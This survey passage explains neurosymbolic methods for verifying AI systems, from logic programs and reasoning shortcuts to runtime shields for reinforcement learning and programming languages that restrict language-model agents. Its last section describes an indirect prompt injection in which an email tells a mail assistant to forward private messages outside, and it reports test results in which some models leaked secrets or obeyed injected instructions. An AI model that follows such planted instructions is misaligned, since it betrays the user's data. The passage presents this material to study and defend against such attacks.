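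FunSearch combines a language model with an evolutionary search, which keeps the best programs found so far and tries variations on them. Suppose the task is to find a formula for the points (1, 3), (2, 6) and (3, 11). The model might suggest y = 3x, which fits the first two points but misses the third by 2. An ordinary program calculates this error. The model then receives the best formulas so far and suggests variations, perhaps y = x² + 2, which fits all three points.

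FunSearch used this loop to find mathematical objects whose existence proves a statement. A similar system, LaSR, also has the language model describe what successful formulas have in common, such as "a power of x plus a constant", and uses these descriptions to guide later suggestions. Chaudhuri reports that LaSR discovered a new scaling law for language models, a formula relating their performance to quantities such as their size.

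Programming agents work similarly. SWE-agent lets a language model edit files, run tests and use the results to choose the next edit, and it performs much better than models that write their answer in one go. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) counts tool-using language models as neurosymbolic for this reason. The model's suggestions are unreliable, but compilers, tests or formal verifiers can filter them.

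The result is only as trustworthy as the filter. Many formulas other than x² + 2 pass through the same three points, so passing the check does not show that a formula is right for x = 4. A machine-checked proof against a specification, covered in the section on AI systems that write programs together with proofs, is a stronger filter. In 2025 Chaudhuri still considered finding entirely new program structures a hard open problem, because language models guide the search best when the solution follows familiar patterns.

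### Gradients through a logic program

Once the program's structure is fixed, the networks inside it still need training. Labels often exist only for the program's final answer. For example, each training example might be two pictures of digits labeled with their sum, but not with the digits themselves. A network can learn from such data if gradients can pass through the symbolic code.

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues published in 2018, makes this possible for logic programs. A programmer writes the rule that the sum is S if the first picture shows X, the second shows Y and X + Y = S. Neural networks supply probabilities for X and Y, and DeepProbLog uses them to compute the probability of S.

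Suppose every picture shows a 1 or a 2. The network reads the first picture as 1 with probability 0.7 and as 2 with probability 0.3. For the second picture, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The sum is 3 if the digits are 1 and 2 or 2 and 1, so

P(sum = 3) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46.

Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second pictures show a 1. The formula is then p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Its derivative is 1 − 2q = −0.2 with respect to p and 1 − 2p = −0.4 with respect to q. If the label is 3, gradient descent lowers both p and q, but lowers q twice as fast. Once q falls below 0.5, the first derivative becomes positive and p rises again. Training on this example alone therefore ends with 1 for the first picture and 2 for the second. If the pictures actually show 2 and 1, training on other examples has to correct the mistake.

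Probabilities of alternative explanations can be added only if the explanations exclude each other. For "at least one digit is 2", adding the probabilities that the first digit is 2 (0.3) and that the second is 2 (0.4) gives 0.7, which counts the case of two 2s twice. DeepProbLog first rewrites the condition as "the first digit is 2, or the first is 1 and the second is 2", which gives the correct 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. For complicated programs, the rewritten formula can become exponentially large.

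*Neurosymbolic Programming in Scallop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes Scallop, a language based on Datalog, which is a logic language for querying tables of data. Scallop lets users trade accuracy for speed. Each fact carries a tag, and the user chooses one operation to combine the tags of facts within a proof and another to combine the tags of alternative proofs. This design is based on the theory of provenance semirings.

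| Tags | Within a proof | Between proofs | Result for "sum = 3" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities | Multiply | Add | 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46 |
| Degrees of confidence | Take the smaller | Take the larger | max(0.4, 0.3) = 0.4 |
| True or false | And | Or | True, since 3 is possible |

Scallop can also keep only the most probable proofs. If it keeps only one, the result here is 0.28, and the gradient leaves out the possibility that the digits are 2 and 1. The original paper, *Scallop*, evaluates the language on eight applications from earlier research.

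Zheng and colleagues consider such languages too inflexible for self-driving cars, because a programmer has to fix in advance how each network output maps to a fact in the logic program. Fixing the mapping is easy for digits but harder for a car that combines cameras, radar and laser scanners.

### What a proof about the symbolic part covers

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a way to verify a neurosymbolic program without analysing its networks. The verifier replaces each network with an arbitrary choice of any value of the right type. If the symbolic code is safe for every choice, the real program is safe too.

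This works for the robot in the first section, whose code prevents it from moving towards a reported obstacle, and for some properties of the guarded machine. If a second network suggests a running speed and the code caps it at 100 revolutions per minute, the machine will never exceed that speed. Controllers and run-time shields, which the next section covers, often rely on such proofs.

The verifier can prove that the machine does not start unless the reader labels both guards "closed". It cannot prove that the machine never starts with an open guard, because an arbitrary reader could label an open guard "closed", and the code would then start the machine. To conclude that the machine is safe, the engineer has to assume that the labels are correct.

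The same limit applies to larger systems. Zheng and colleagues propose NeuroStrata, a design for self-driving cars in which the top layer of the perception system is a symbolic scene graph. The graph lists objects and how they relate, such as a pedestrian crossing a road. They plan to verify this layer formally, for instance by proving that no pedestrian and vehicle overlap in the graph. The proof would not cover the neural networks in the lower layers, so it could still hold if those networks missed a pedestrian and left that person out of the graph.

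### Reasoning shortcuts

Training the networks together with the symbolic code does not justify the assumption. A program can give the right answer for every training example even though its network labels every picture wrongly, a failure called a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose the machine also has an alarm that sounds when exactly one guard is open. This is the logical operation XOR, with 0 for closed and 1 for open. The engineer trains the reader with the alarm as the only label.

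| Actual guards | Correct alarm | Labels from a reader that swaps 0 and 1 | Resulting alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | Off | 1, 1 | Off |
| 0, 1 | On | 1, 0 | On |
| 1, 0 | On | 0, 1 | On |
| 1, 1 | Off | 0, 0 | Off |

The swapped reader fits every possible example, so more data of the same kind cannot rule it out. If the network's starting weights are not biased toward either label, training is equally likely to produce either reader, and about half of all successful runs would end with the swapped one.

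The alarm still works in those runs, but the reader becomes dangerous when the engineer reuses it in the program that starts the machine. When both guards are open, the swapped reader labels them "closed" and the machine starts. The proof about the starting rule is still valid, because the machine started only after the reader had labelled both guards "closed".

An operator would soon notice this fault, because the machine would also fail to start with both guards closed. But in a program with dozens of learned concepts, a swap between two of them may affect only rare situations.

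Whether a shortcut exists depends on the symbolic code and the data. If one network reads both digits and the data include pairs of equal digits, there is no shortcut. Two pictures of a 1 must add up to 2, so the network has to read each as 1, and the same argument works for every other digit. If the data contain only pairs of a 1 and a 2, the sum is always 3, so a network that swaps the two digits still fits the data. Using separate networks for the two pictures can also allow a shortcut, because one could read every digit as one too high and the other as one too low.

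Several remedies follow from this:

- The engineer can label some pictures directly. In the guard example, one labelled picture is enough in principle to rule out the swap. With many concepts, each needs labels, and avoiding those labels was one of the reasons for training on final answers.
- The same reader can learn from a second task. Examples of when the machine may start would rule out the swap, as long as they include both guards open or both closed.
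- The engineer can train several readers from different starting weights and compare them. With five readers, the chance that all are correct or all are swapped is only 1 in 16. A disagreement reveals the problem but does not show which readers are right.

### Carrying uncertainty through a program

Even a reader that has learned the right concepts sometimes makes mistakes. A program can allow for them by working with sets of possible labels instead of assuming that every label is correct.

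Conformal prediction produces such sets. The engineer first runs the network on labelled pictures that were not used in training. Suppose the correct label receives a probability of at least 0.2 on 95% of them. The method then returns, for each new picture, every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If the network gives 0.55 to "0" and 0.41 to "8", the set is {0, 8}. For new pictures from the same source, the set contains the correct label about 95% of the time.

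Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, use these sets to find the program that a user wants. In their example, the user has four handwritten digits and wants to count those above 5. The sets for the digits are {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The second digit is actually 0, so the user says the answer is 2. If the network reads that digit as 8, the correct program returns 3, and an ordinary synthesiser rejects it. With sets, the correct program returns {2, 3}, which contains the user's answer, so the synthesiser keeps it as a candidate.

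Wrong programs are also harder to rule out. A program that counts numbers below 4 returns {1, 2}, which also contains 2. The tool, SmartLabel, therefore asks the user questions, such as what the second picture shows. It chooses the question whose least helpful answer would eliminate the most programs. If the user answers 0, a program that counts numbers strictly between 6 and 9 can only return 1, so SmartLabel discards it.

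Trying every combination of labels is slow, since five pictures with four possible labels each have 1,024 combinations. SmartLabel reduces this number by working backwards from a program's output. For the program that counts numbers below 4 to return 2, the second digit must be 0, because the last two are certainly too large. On 112 tasks in image editing, arithmetic and image search, SmartLabel found the intended program 98% of the time, with an average of 4.9 questions. Earlier methods reached at most 65%.

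Conformal sets could also help with the guarded machine. The code would start the machine only if both sets contain "closed" and nothing else. This replaces the assumption of a perfect reader with a statistical guarantee, which has several limits:

- Errors add up. If each of four sets has a 95% chance of containing the correct label, all four do so with a probability that may be as low as 80%.
- The 95% is an average over all pictures. If a guard is open in only 4% of them, the sets could miss every open guard and still be right 96% of the time. The engineer should calibrate the sets separately for open and closed guards.
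- The guarantee can fail if conditions change, for example when a camera gets dirty.

Calibration also exposes a reader that swaps the two labels. Such a reader gives the correct label a very low probability, perhaps 0.01, so the cut-off has to fall to about that value. Nearly every set then contains both labels, and the machine does not start.

### The RAIL principles

Chiatti and colleagues propose four scales for describing neurosymbolic systems: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. Reasoning ranges from implicit pattern matching to formal logic, and learning ranges from none to continual. Interfacing describes how easily people and systems can exchange knowledge. The assurances scale is the most relevant to verification.

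| Assurance | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requires external validation | Training ignores the requirement, so someone has to check the result separately | An ordinary image classifier |
| Relaxed or mixed constraints | Training penalises violations, or a final layer blocks some of them | Losses derived from logical formulas |
| Verified ex post | A tool checks the system after training | A network with a robustness proof |
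| Verified by design | The system's structure rules out violations | AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system whose proofs Lean checks |

They find that stronger assurances tend to require more explicit reasoning. They also point out that a verified result may come without an explanation. For example, AlphaProof's proofs are correct, but it cannot produce an explanation of why it tried a particular intermediate step.

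The scale describes a whole system, but a guarantee concerns only one property. Chiatti and colleagues count the rules of Go as a guarantee by design for AlphaGo, but the rules prevent only illegal moves, not bad ones. The guarded machine would be at both ends of the scale, because its speed limit holds by design while its protection against open guards requires external validation.

According to Chiatti and colleagues, assurances are the hardest of the four dimensions for industrial AI. Companies typically train networks separately and connect them with hand-written code, which leaves no guarantee about the whole system. Chiatti and colleagues recommend replacing some of this code with differentiable logic, so that the networks can learn from the final result. This creates a risk for safety-critical systems, because a network trained only on the final result might swap concepts such as "open"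 and "closed", while one trained on pictures with those labels is unlikely to. Engineers who use this approach should therefore keep some direct labels for every concept that a safety proof depends on.

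## Control policies written as programs, and runtime shields

A policy is the rule a controller uses to choose an action in each state, such as "brake if the gap is below 20 metres". In reinforcement learning, a computer learns a policy, usually a neural network, by trial and error from a numerical reward. Symbolic code can make such a controller checkable in two ways. Engineers can replace the trained network with a short program that imitates it, then verify the program. They can also keep the network and add a shield, which checks each proposed action at run time and replaces it if it could break a safety property.

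### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree selects an action through a series of tests, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which specifies the action. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, so a verifier has to consider at most 385 cases per decision, compared with up to 2³⁰⁰ for a network with 300 uncertain neurons.

Good decision trees are hard to learn by trial and error. On a simple balancing task, an older method that directly trains trees earned about half the maximum reward, even after 200,000 practice runs. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) therefore train a network first, then copy it into a tree with an algorithm called VIPER.

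A tree fitted only to recordings of the network makes small mistakes, which lead to states that the network never visited and the recordings don't cover. VIPER therefore lets the tree control the system, looks up what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. VIPER takes this procedure from an earlier method, DAGGER.

VIPER's own addition is to weight each state by how much a mistake there could lower the expected score. Suppose the ball in the video game Pong is far away, and the network's expected scores for "up", "stay" and "down" are 12, 11.9 and 11.9. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, they are 12, 11 and 11. The gap between best and worst is ten times larger in the second state, so that state counts ten times as much in training. The tree can then be much smaller, and for perfect play at Pong, VIPER needed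 769 nodes while DAGGER needed 7,967.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Reward: tree and network | Property proved | Solver time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari Pong, from positions and speeds | 769 | 21 and 21 | Same action for all states near each of five states | Under 3 s each |
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 | 250 and 250 | Never loses, after a repair | Under 5 s |
| Pole balanced on a moving cart | 3 | 200 and 200 | Pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
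| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | 9,757 | 4,014 and 4,189 | None reported | – |

The 31-node tree played simplified Pong perfectly in 50 test games. But the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues could read the tree, so they found the bad decision and added one node to correct it. The solver then proved that the corrected tree never loses. The original network did not fail in that position, but nobody could check whether it fails in others.

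For comparison, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on a separately trained Pong network for four of the five states, and found no answer for the fifth within an hour. Network verifiers have improved greatly since 2018, so this gap is probably smaller now. The cart-pole proof is also weaker than it looks, because it uses a linear approximation of the physics and covers only ten steps. In the 2026 competition for control loops, CORA covered 500 steps for a network controller.

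A decision tree trained to imitate a neural network can also reproduce the network's faults. In the pole-balancing task, the reward only required that the pole not fall, so neither the network nor its tree reliably returned the pole to upright. Bastani and colleagues had to train a tree to imitate a classical controller instead to get that property.

Later research found further limits to VIPER. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER's tree performs badly when no tree approximates the teacher well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that they can also be too deep for a person to follow. Training the teacher takes up most of VIPER's running time. In *Optimizing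 Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), VIPER and its teacher network took up to eight hours to train, while a newer method that trains the tree directly took at most two, although the code was not optimised.

### A program that drives a racing car

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, copied a network into a short program instead of a tree. An engineer first writes a sketch, which is a grammar that limits the programs the search may consider. For the car-racing simulator TORCS, the sketch allowed "if" statements that switch between standard feedback controllers. The search then looked for the program whose outputs were closest to the network's. Without the sketch, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a race.

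One resulting program sets the car's acceleration. It uses two of 29 sensors, the engine speed r (scaled from 0 to 1) and the position on the track:

acceleration = 3.97(T − r) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of T − r) + 48.79(previous r − r).

The target T is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise.

| Track | Network | Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CG-Speedway-1, used in training | 54.3 s per lap | 61.6 s per lap |
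| Aalborg, used in training | 109.7 s | 158.9 s |
| CG Track 2, new | Crashed after 1,608 m | 100.6 s |
| E-Road, new | Crashed after 1,902 m | 111.6 s |
| Alpine 2, new | Crashed after 1,688 m | 196.7 s |
| Ruudskogen, new | Crashed after 3,232 m | 199.8 s |

The program was 13% slower than the network on one training track and 45% slower on the other, but it finished on all four new tracks. It also steered more smoothly. These results do not show that programs usually generalise better than networks, because the program may have finished simply by driving more cautiously. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examines TORCS and two other tasks, and argues that such benchmarks are a poor measure of what programs can do.

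The program is simple enough to verify by hand. Suppose the changes in r over the last six readings add up to less than 0.006. From one step to the next, a switch in T can change the first term by 3.97 × 0.04 ≈ 0.159, and the change in r can add 3.97 × 0.006 ≈ 0.024. The second term can change by about 0.002 and the third by 48.79 × 0.006 ≈ 0.293. The acceleration command therefore changes by at most about 0.478. Verma and colleagues proved a limit of 0.49 automatically. Their neural network, with three layers of 600 neurons and several smaller layers, was too large for verifiers at the time.

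They also proved that the acceleration command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03, but they concede that this bound is not very useful because the simulator cuts off such extreme values. Neither proof shows that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a model of the car, which a readable controller does not include.

Researchers have since tried the reverse procedure. At the March 2026 meeting in Japan on which Zheng and colleagues reported, Mark Santolucito described building a small state machine from recorded runs, encoding it exactly as a neural network, and then training the network to improve it. He argued that this combines formal guarantees with better performance. However, a proof about the original state machine does not automatically apply once training has changed the weights.

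### Why a shield has to look ahead

Suppose a warehouse robot moves on eight squares.

| A1: floor | A2: floor | A3: floor | A4: floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B1: belt | B2: belt | B3: belt | B4: pit |

On the floor, the robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring floor square. It can also move between A1 and B1, but a barrier separates the two rows everywhere else. The belt carries the robot one square to the right each step, unless the robot moves from B1 up to A1. The robot must never enter the pit.

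A shield that checks only the next step would let the robot wait on B1, because the belt only takes it to B2. It would then allow the move to B3, where every action leads to the pit.

A correct shield works backwards. It starts with the seven squares outside the pit and repeatedly removes any square where no action is certain to keep the robot in the set:

1. It removes B3, because every action there leads to B4.
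2. It removes B2, because every action there leads to B3.
3. It keeps B1, because moving up leads to A1. No other square has to go.

In each remaining square, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the robot in the set. In B1 the only such action is "up", so the shield intervenes three steps before the robot would fall.

If the wheels can slip, a robot that tries to climb from B1 may end up on B2. The calculation treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome, so it removes B1 too, and the shield stops the robot from stepping onto the belt at all.

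### From temporal logic to a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, automate this calculation for properties in linear temporal logic. The logic adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("in the next step") to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". In one of their examples, a controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. One part of the specification is

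G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

which means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more seconds.

The algorithm turns the specification into a small state machine that tracks, for example, how long ago the valve last moved. It combines this with a model of the tank, in which up to 2 litres per second flow in through an open valve and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The combination has 602 states, and the algorithm removes the losing ones as in the warehouse example. The resulting shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the tank to its 100-litre limit.

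A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the learner chooses and replace it only if that action is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

The algorithm took 2 seconds to build a shield for a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs, 0.6 seconds for a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, and 2 seconds for a simulated car. Agents with shields never broke the safety rules, and they often learned faster. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, the shield made no difference to performance.

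### Where the guarantee stops

If the environment does something that a shield's model rules out, the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues counts the game as won, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on. In the warehouse, a shield whose model omits wheel slip would let the robot step onto B1, and the robot could slip and fall into the pit. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable.

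Models also grow quickly. The number of states in the calculation is the number in the model multiplied by the number in the specification, and each additional moving object multiplies the number in the model. On a 9-by-9 grid, one object has 81 possible positions, and four objects have about 43 million combinations of positions. Engineers can make the model smaller by including only what matters for safety. For the simulated car, the shield's only input is which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall.

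A worst-case shield can also block useful behaviour. The warehouse shield closes the belt even if the wheels slip only once in a million climbs, so a robot whose charger is on B1 can never recharge. A shield may also choose badly among several safe actions. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that common shields pick a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback controller. Their shield simulates safe paths for several steps and uses the results to update the expected rewards. In grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path.

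### Improving the shield during training

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, which updates the shield as the network learns so that it blocks fewer actions unnecessarily. Its controller has a network, a symbolic policy and an invariant, which here is a set of safe states that the symbolic policy never leaves. The controller takes the network's action if every next state that the environment model allows is in the invariant. Otherwise it uses the symbolic policy. This check does not depend on the network's weights, so training can change them without affecting the safety guarantee.

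Training repeats three steps:

1. The network learns to imitate the current symbolic policy.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the network, while the symbolic policy and the invariant stay fixed.
3. The algorithm looks for a new symbolic policy that imitates the improved controller, and proves it safe with a new invariant.

Suppose a car closes in on another at v = 10 m/s, and the first symbolic policy brakes at b = 2.5 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) = 20 metres to stop closing the gap, so the shield keeps the car at least that far away. If the network learns to brake harder, the next symbolic policy might brake at 5 m/s² and need only 10 metres, so the shield would let the network drive closer. Anderson and colleagues saw a similar effect in a cruise-control task, where a car with a fixed shield slowed down first and REVEL's car closed the gap more quickly without crashing.

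The symbolic policies use a linear formula in each region of the state space, which makes them easy to verify. By contrast, leading verifiers could not verify any network from these tasks within half an hour.

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL on ten control tasks with DDPG, an ordinary learning algorithm, and CPO, an algorithm intended for safe learning. DDPG and CPO both broke the safety rules in eight tasks. On a pendulum, CPO broke them an average of 9,906 times per run. REVEL outperformed a fixed shield on four tasks, two of them by a wide margin.

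Updating the shield can add hours to training. Shield updates took less than two minutes for each of the two tasks with the simplest safety properties, but 1.5 to 7.7 hours for each of the others, where they accounted for 87% of training time on average. For one noisy driving task, network updates took 16 minutes and shield updates took about seven hours. Engineers also had to build the first shield and a worst-case model of each environment by hand, and REVEL never updates that model.

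### Learned models and hidden states

More recent shields learn the model from data, which introduces statistical error. Suppose the warehouse robot slipped in 1% of test climbs, and its designer accepts a total risk of 5%. A shield that uses this estimate would allow five trips onto the belt, with a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%. If the true slip rate is 2%, the total risk of those five trips is 9.6%.

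*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range that contains the true probability with high confidence. The shield uses the worst value in the range and tracks how much of the risk budget remains. If the slip rate could be as high as 2%, the budget falls from 5% to (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98 ≈ 3.1% after one successful trip and to about 1.1% after two. This is too little to guarantee the robot a third trip, but the shield can still let it choose one at random with a probability of up to 54%.

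Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for the whole range. More data narrows the range, so the shield blocks less. In their experiments, the shields remained safe and the agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew, whereas a leading method based on single estimates could break the safety limit. The guarantee is probabilistic in two ways, because the range may miss the true value and, even if it doesn't, the designer has accepted some risk. The data must come from earlier runs or a simulator, and a simulator's errors carry over into the shield.

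For continuous motion, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, which estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. A backup policy computed in advance takes over when necessary. The safety guarantee holds only with high probability and depends on the model being properly calibrated.

Partial observation makes shielding harder because the shield cannot determine the exact state. Suppose the warehouse robot's sensor reports its column but not its row. In column 1, the robot could be on A1 or B1, so the shield allows only "up", which is safe on both. If the wheels do not slip, the robot must then be on A1, and the shield can permit other moves again. The shield therefore has to track the set of squares the robot could be on. Seven squares outside the pit give 127 possible sets, and 20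 squares would give more than a million. For this reason, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) builds shields from smaller parts. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that existing shields for partial observation still require known dynamics.

Zheng and colleagues plan to combine verified programs with run-time checks in NeuroStrata, their design for self-driving cars. A theorem prover would check the program that plans the route, and run-time checks would keep steering and throttle commands within limits. Their early results covered only perception, but by March 2026 they had also applied the design to choosing drone landing sites, with safety rules that a language model writes and people review.

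## Programming languages that limit what an AI agent can do

A language-model agent acts on a computer by calling tools (functions such as "read the mail" or "send a file") or by writing code that calls them. Ordinary software carries out each of these actions, so a programming language can limit them without any proof about the language model. A shield for a robot, by contrast, needs a model of the robot's surroundings.

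Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her new mail and send the summary to her manager. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward other mail to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in data that the agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example and notes that training and filters make such attacks less likely to succeed but do not guarantee that they will fail. A language-based defence limits what the agent can do even if the model follows the stranger's instruction.

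### Capability types

A capability is a value in a program that grants access to something, such as a file or a network connection. In a capability-safe language, code cannot create a capability that it wasn't given, so an agent without a network capability cannot send anything over the network.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, present TACIT, which uses the programming language Scala 3. The Scala compiler can record in a function's type which capabilities the function uses. The agent writes Scala code instead of calling tools directly, and TACIT runs the code only if it compiles. Private data arrive in a sealed container. The agent can apply a function to the contents, but only a pure function, which uses no capabilities at all. Suppose `mail` is a sealed message and `out` is a file that the agent may write to:

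```
mail.map(text => text.length)
mail.map(text => { out.write(text); text })
```

The first line computes the length of the message and seals the result. The second line would copy the message into the file, but the compiler rejects it before it runs because its type shows that it uses `out`.

The agent's own model never receives the message. If its code prints a sealed value, the contents are shown to the user, but the model gets only a row of asterisks. To get a summary, the code passes the sealed value to a second, trusted model that has no tools, and the summary comes back sealed. Capabilities also expire, so when the agent requests access to a folder for one block of code, the compiler rejects any code that would keep that access after the block ends.

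TACIT guarantees that code which compiles can use only the capabilities it received, and cannot pass sealed content to the agent's model or to an unauthorised destination. The guarantee does not cover information that leaks through timing, or anything that an outside program does once the agent has started it. Users have to trust the Scala compiler, the runtime, the second model and TACIT's library of about 1,000 lines, which also checks file paths at run time. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the core of the type system, but Odersky and colleagues still lack a proof that the restricted version of Scala they give to agents provides this guarantee.

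Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 were each tested on 131 trials. Some trials contained injected instructions, and in others the user asked for secrets directly or under a false pretext. Neither model leaked anything when the data was sealed. Without sealing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

Writing typed code reduced agents' performance only slightly, if at all. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, three models completed 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks in Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% when writing Scala, down from 43.3%. However, these benchmarks mainly measure how having to write Scala affects performance, and a strict policy can reduce it much more.

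The approach also works in other languages. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, built a similar system, ELBA, in Haskell, where a function's type shows which effects it can have. Each request to the model is a function call that specifies the type the model's program must have. If the program does not have that type, ELBA sends back the compiler's error message and the model tries again.

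Any property that Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs provably also holds for programs that call an agent. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, type-checks the reply and runs it. The result is an ordinary program of the same type, so Haskell's guarantees apply. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs, much as a verifier for neurosymbolic programs lets each network return any value.

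In one test, the agent had to write bibliographies, and the types allowed it to save only entries fetched from a publication database. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The types do not guarantee that an entry is relevant to the topic.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data and gives every result a label based on the labels of its inputs. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, uses one label for who may read the data and another for whether its source is trusted. If Anna, Ben and Carl may read one message and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a text that combines them. If either message is untrusted, the combined text is also untrusted.

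Before each tool call, ordinary code can check two rules:

- A call with important consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- A call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient may read that data.

Language models make security labels hard to track. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet tell which inputs a model's output depends on, so the output has to carry the labels of everything the model read. After reading one message from a stranger, an assistant could not even send a summary to a manager, because the summary would carry that message's label.

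FIDES and CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, both address this with a two-model design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planner reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The mail task then has three steps:

1. The planner calls the tool that reads mail. The messages go into a variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name.
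2. The quarantined model summarises the messages and stores the summary in a second variable.
3. The planner sends the second variable to the manager.

The stranger's message can distort the summary, but it cannot change the recipient or add a step, because the planner set the recipient and the steps from the user's request alone.

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, in a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter tracks the labels as the program runs. Planning in advance works poorly for a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", because the steps depend on what is in the list. FIDES lets the planner query the quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of untrusted information, so a policy may allow it where it would block free text.

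For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. If the same sequence of tool calls runs on two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets, an outsider must see the same results. The property does not cover what an outsider learns from the agent's choice of calls. For example, if an assistant accepts an invitation only when a private calendar is free, the acceptance reveals something about the calendar. Preventing such leaks would forbid nearly every visible action after the agent has read anything private.

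According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), such systems trust the user, the planner's model and the tools. The initial labels must also be correct. TACIT assumes less about the agent's model, which it treats as a possible attacker.

Information-flow rules can block many legitimate tasks. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL and ELBA on 21 tasks in a simulated Slack workspace from the AgentDojo benchmark. For this test, ELBA used an existing Haskell library for information-flow control. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when it was not under attack.

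| Model | CaMeL, no policy | CaMeL, with policy | ELBA, no policy | ELBA, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

With the policies on, CaMeL loses more than 60% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, and ELBA loses more than a third. ELBA does better partly because its agents can read data and then decide on the next call, but it takes about three times as long. ELBA's developers made this comparison. Odersky and colleagues quote CaMeL's published scores on the same workspace, which are 48.6% and 68.6% with two earlier models, so the loss evidently varies with the model or the set-up.

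TACIT scored lower than CaMeL in some AgentDojo tests and higher in others, though Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' scores as comparable. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks, compared with 81.4% for CaMeL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of travel tasks, compared with 1.4% for CaMeL.

All four models in the table resisted every standard attack without any policy, so these attacks no longer show what protection the policies add. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by making the part of the agent that read an injected instruction obey it. Between 16% and 42% of these simulated attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model. None succeeded with policies, but the share of tasks completed fell by 23 to 33 percentage points.

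### Rules over tool calls

A policy language leaves the agent as it is and adds rules that a separate program checks at run time. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a check and an enforcement. A rule for the mail assistant could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_file
trigger SendFile
check !is_to_colleague
enforce user_inspection
end
```

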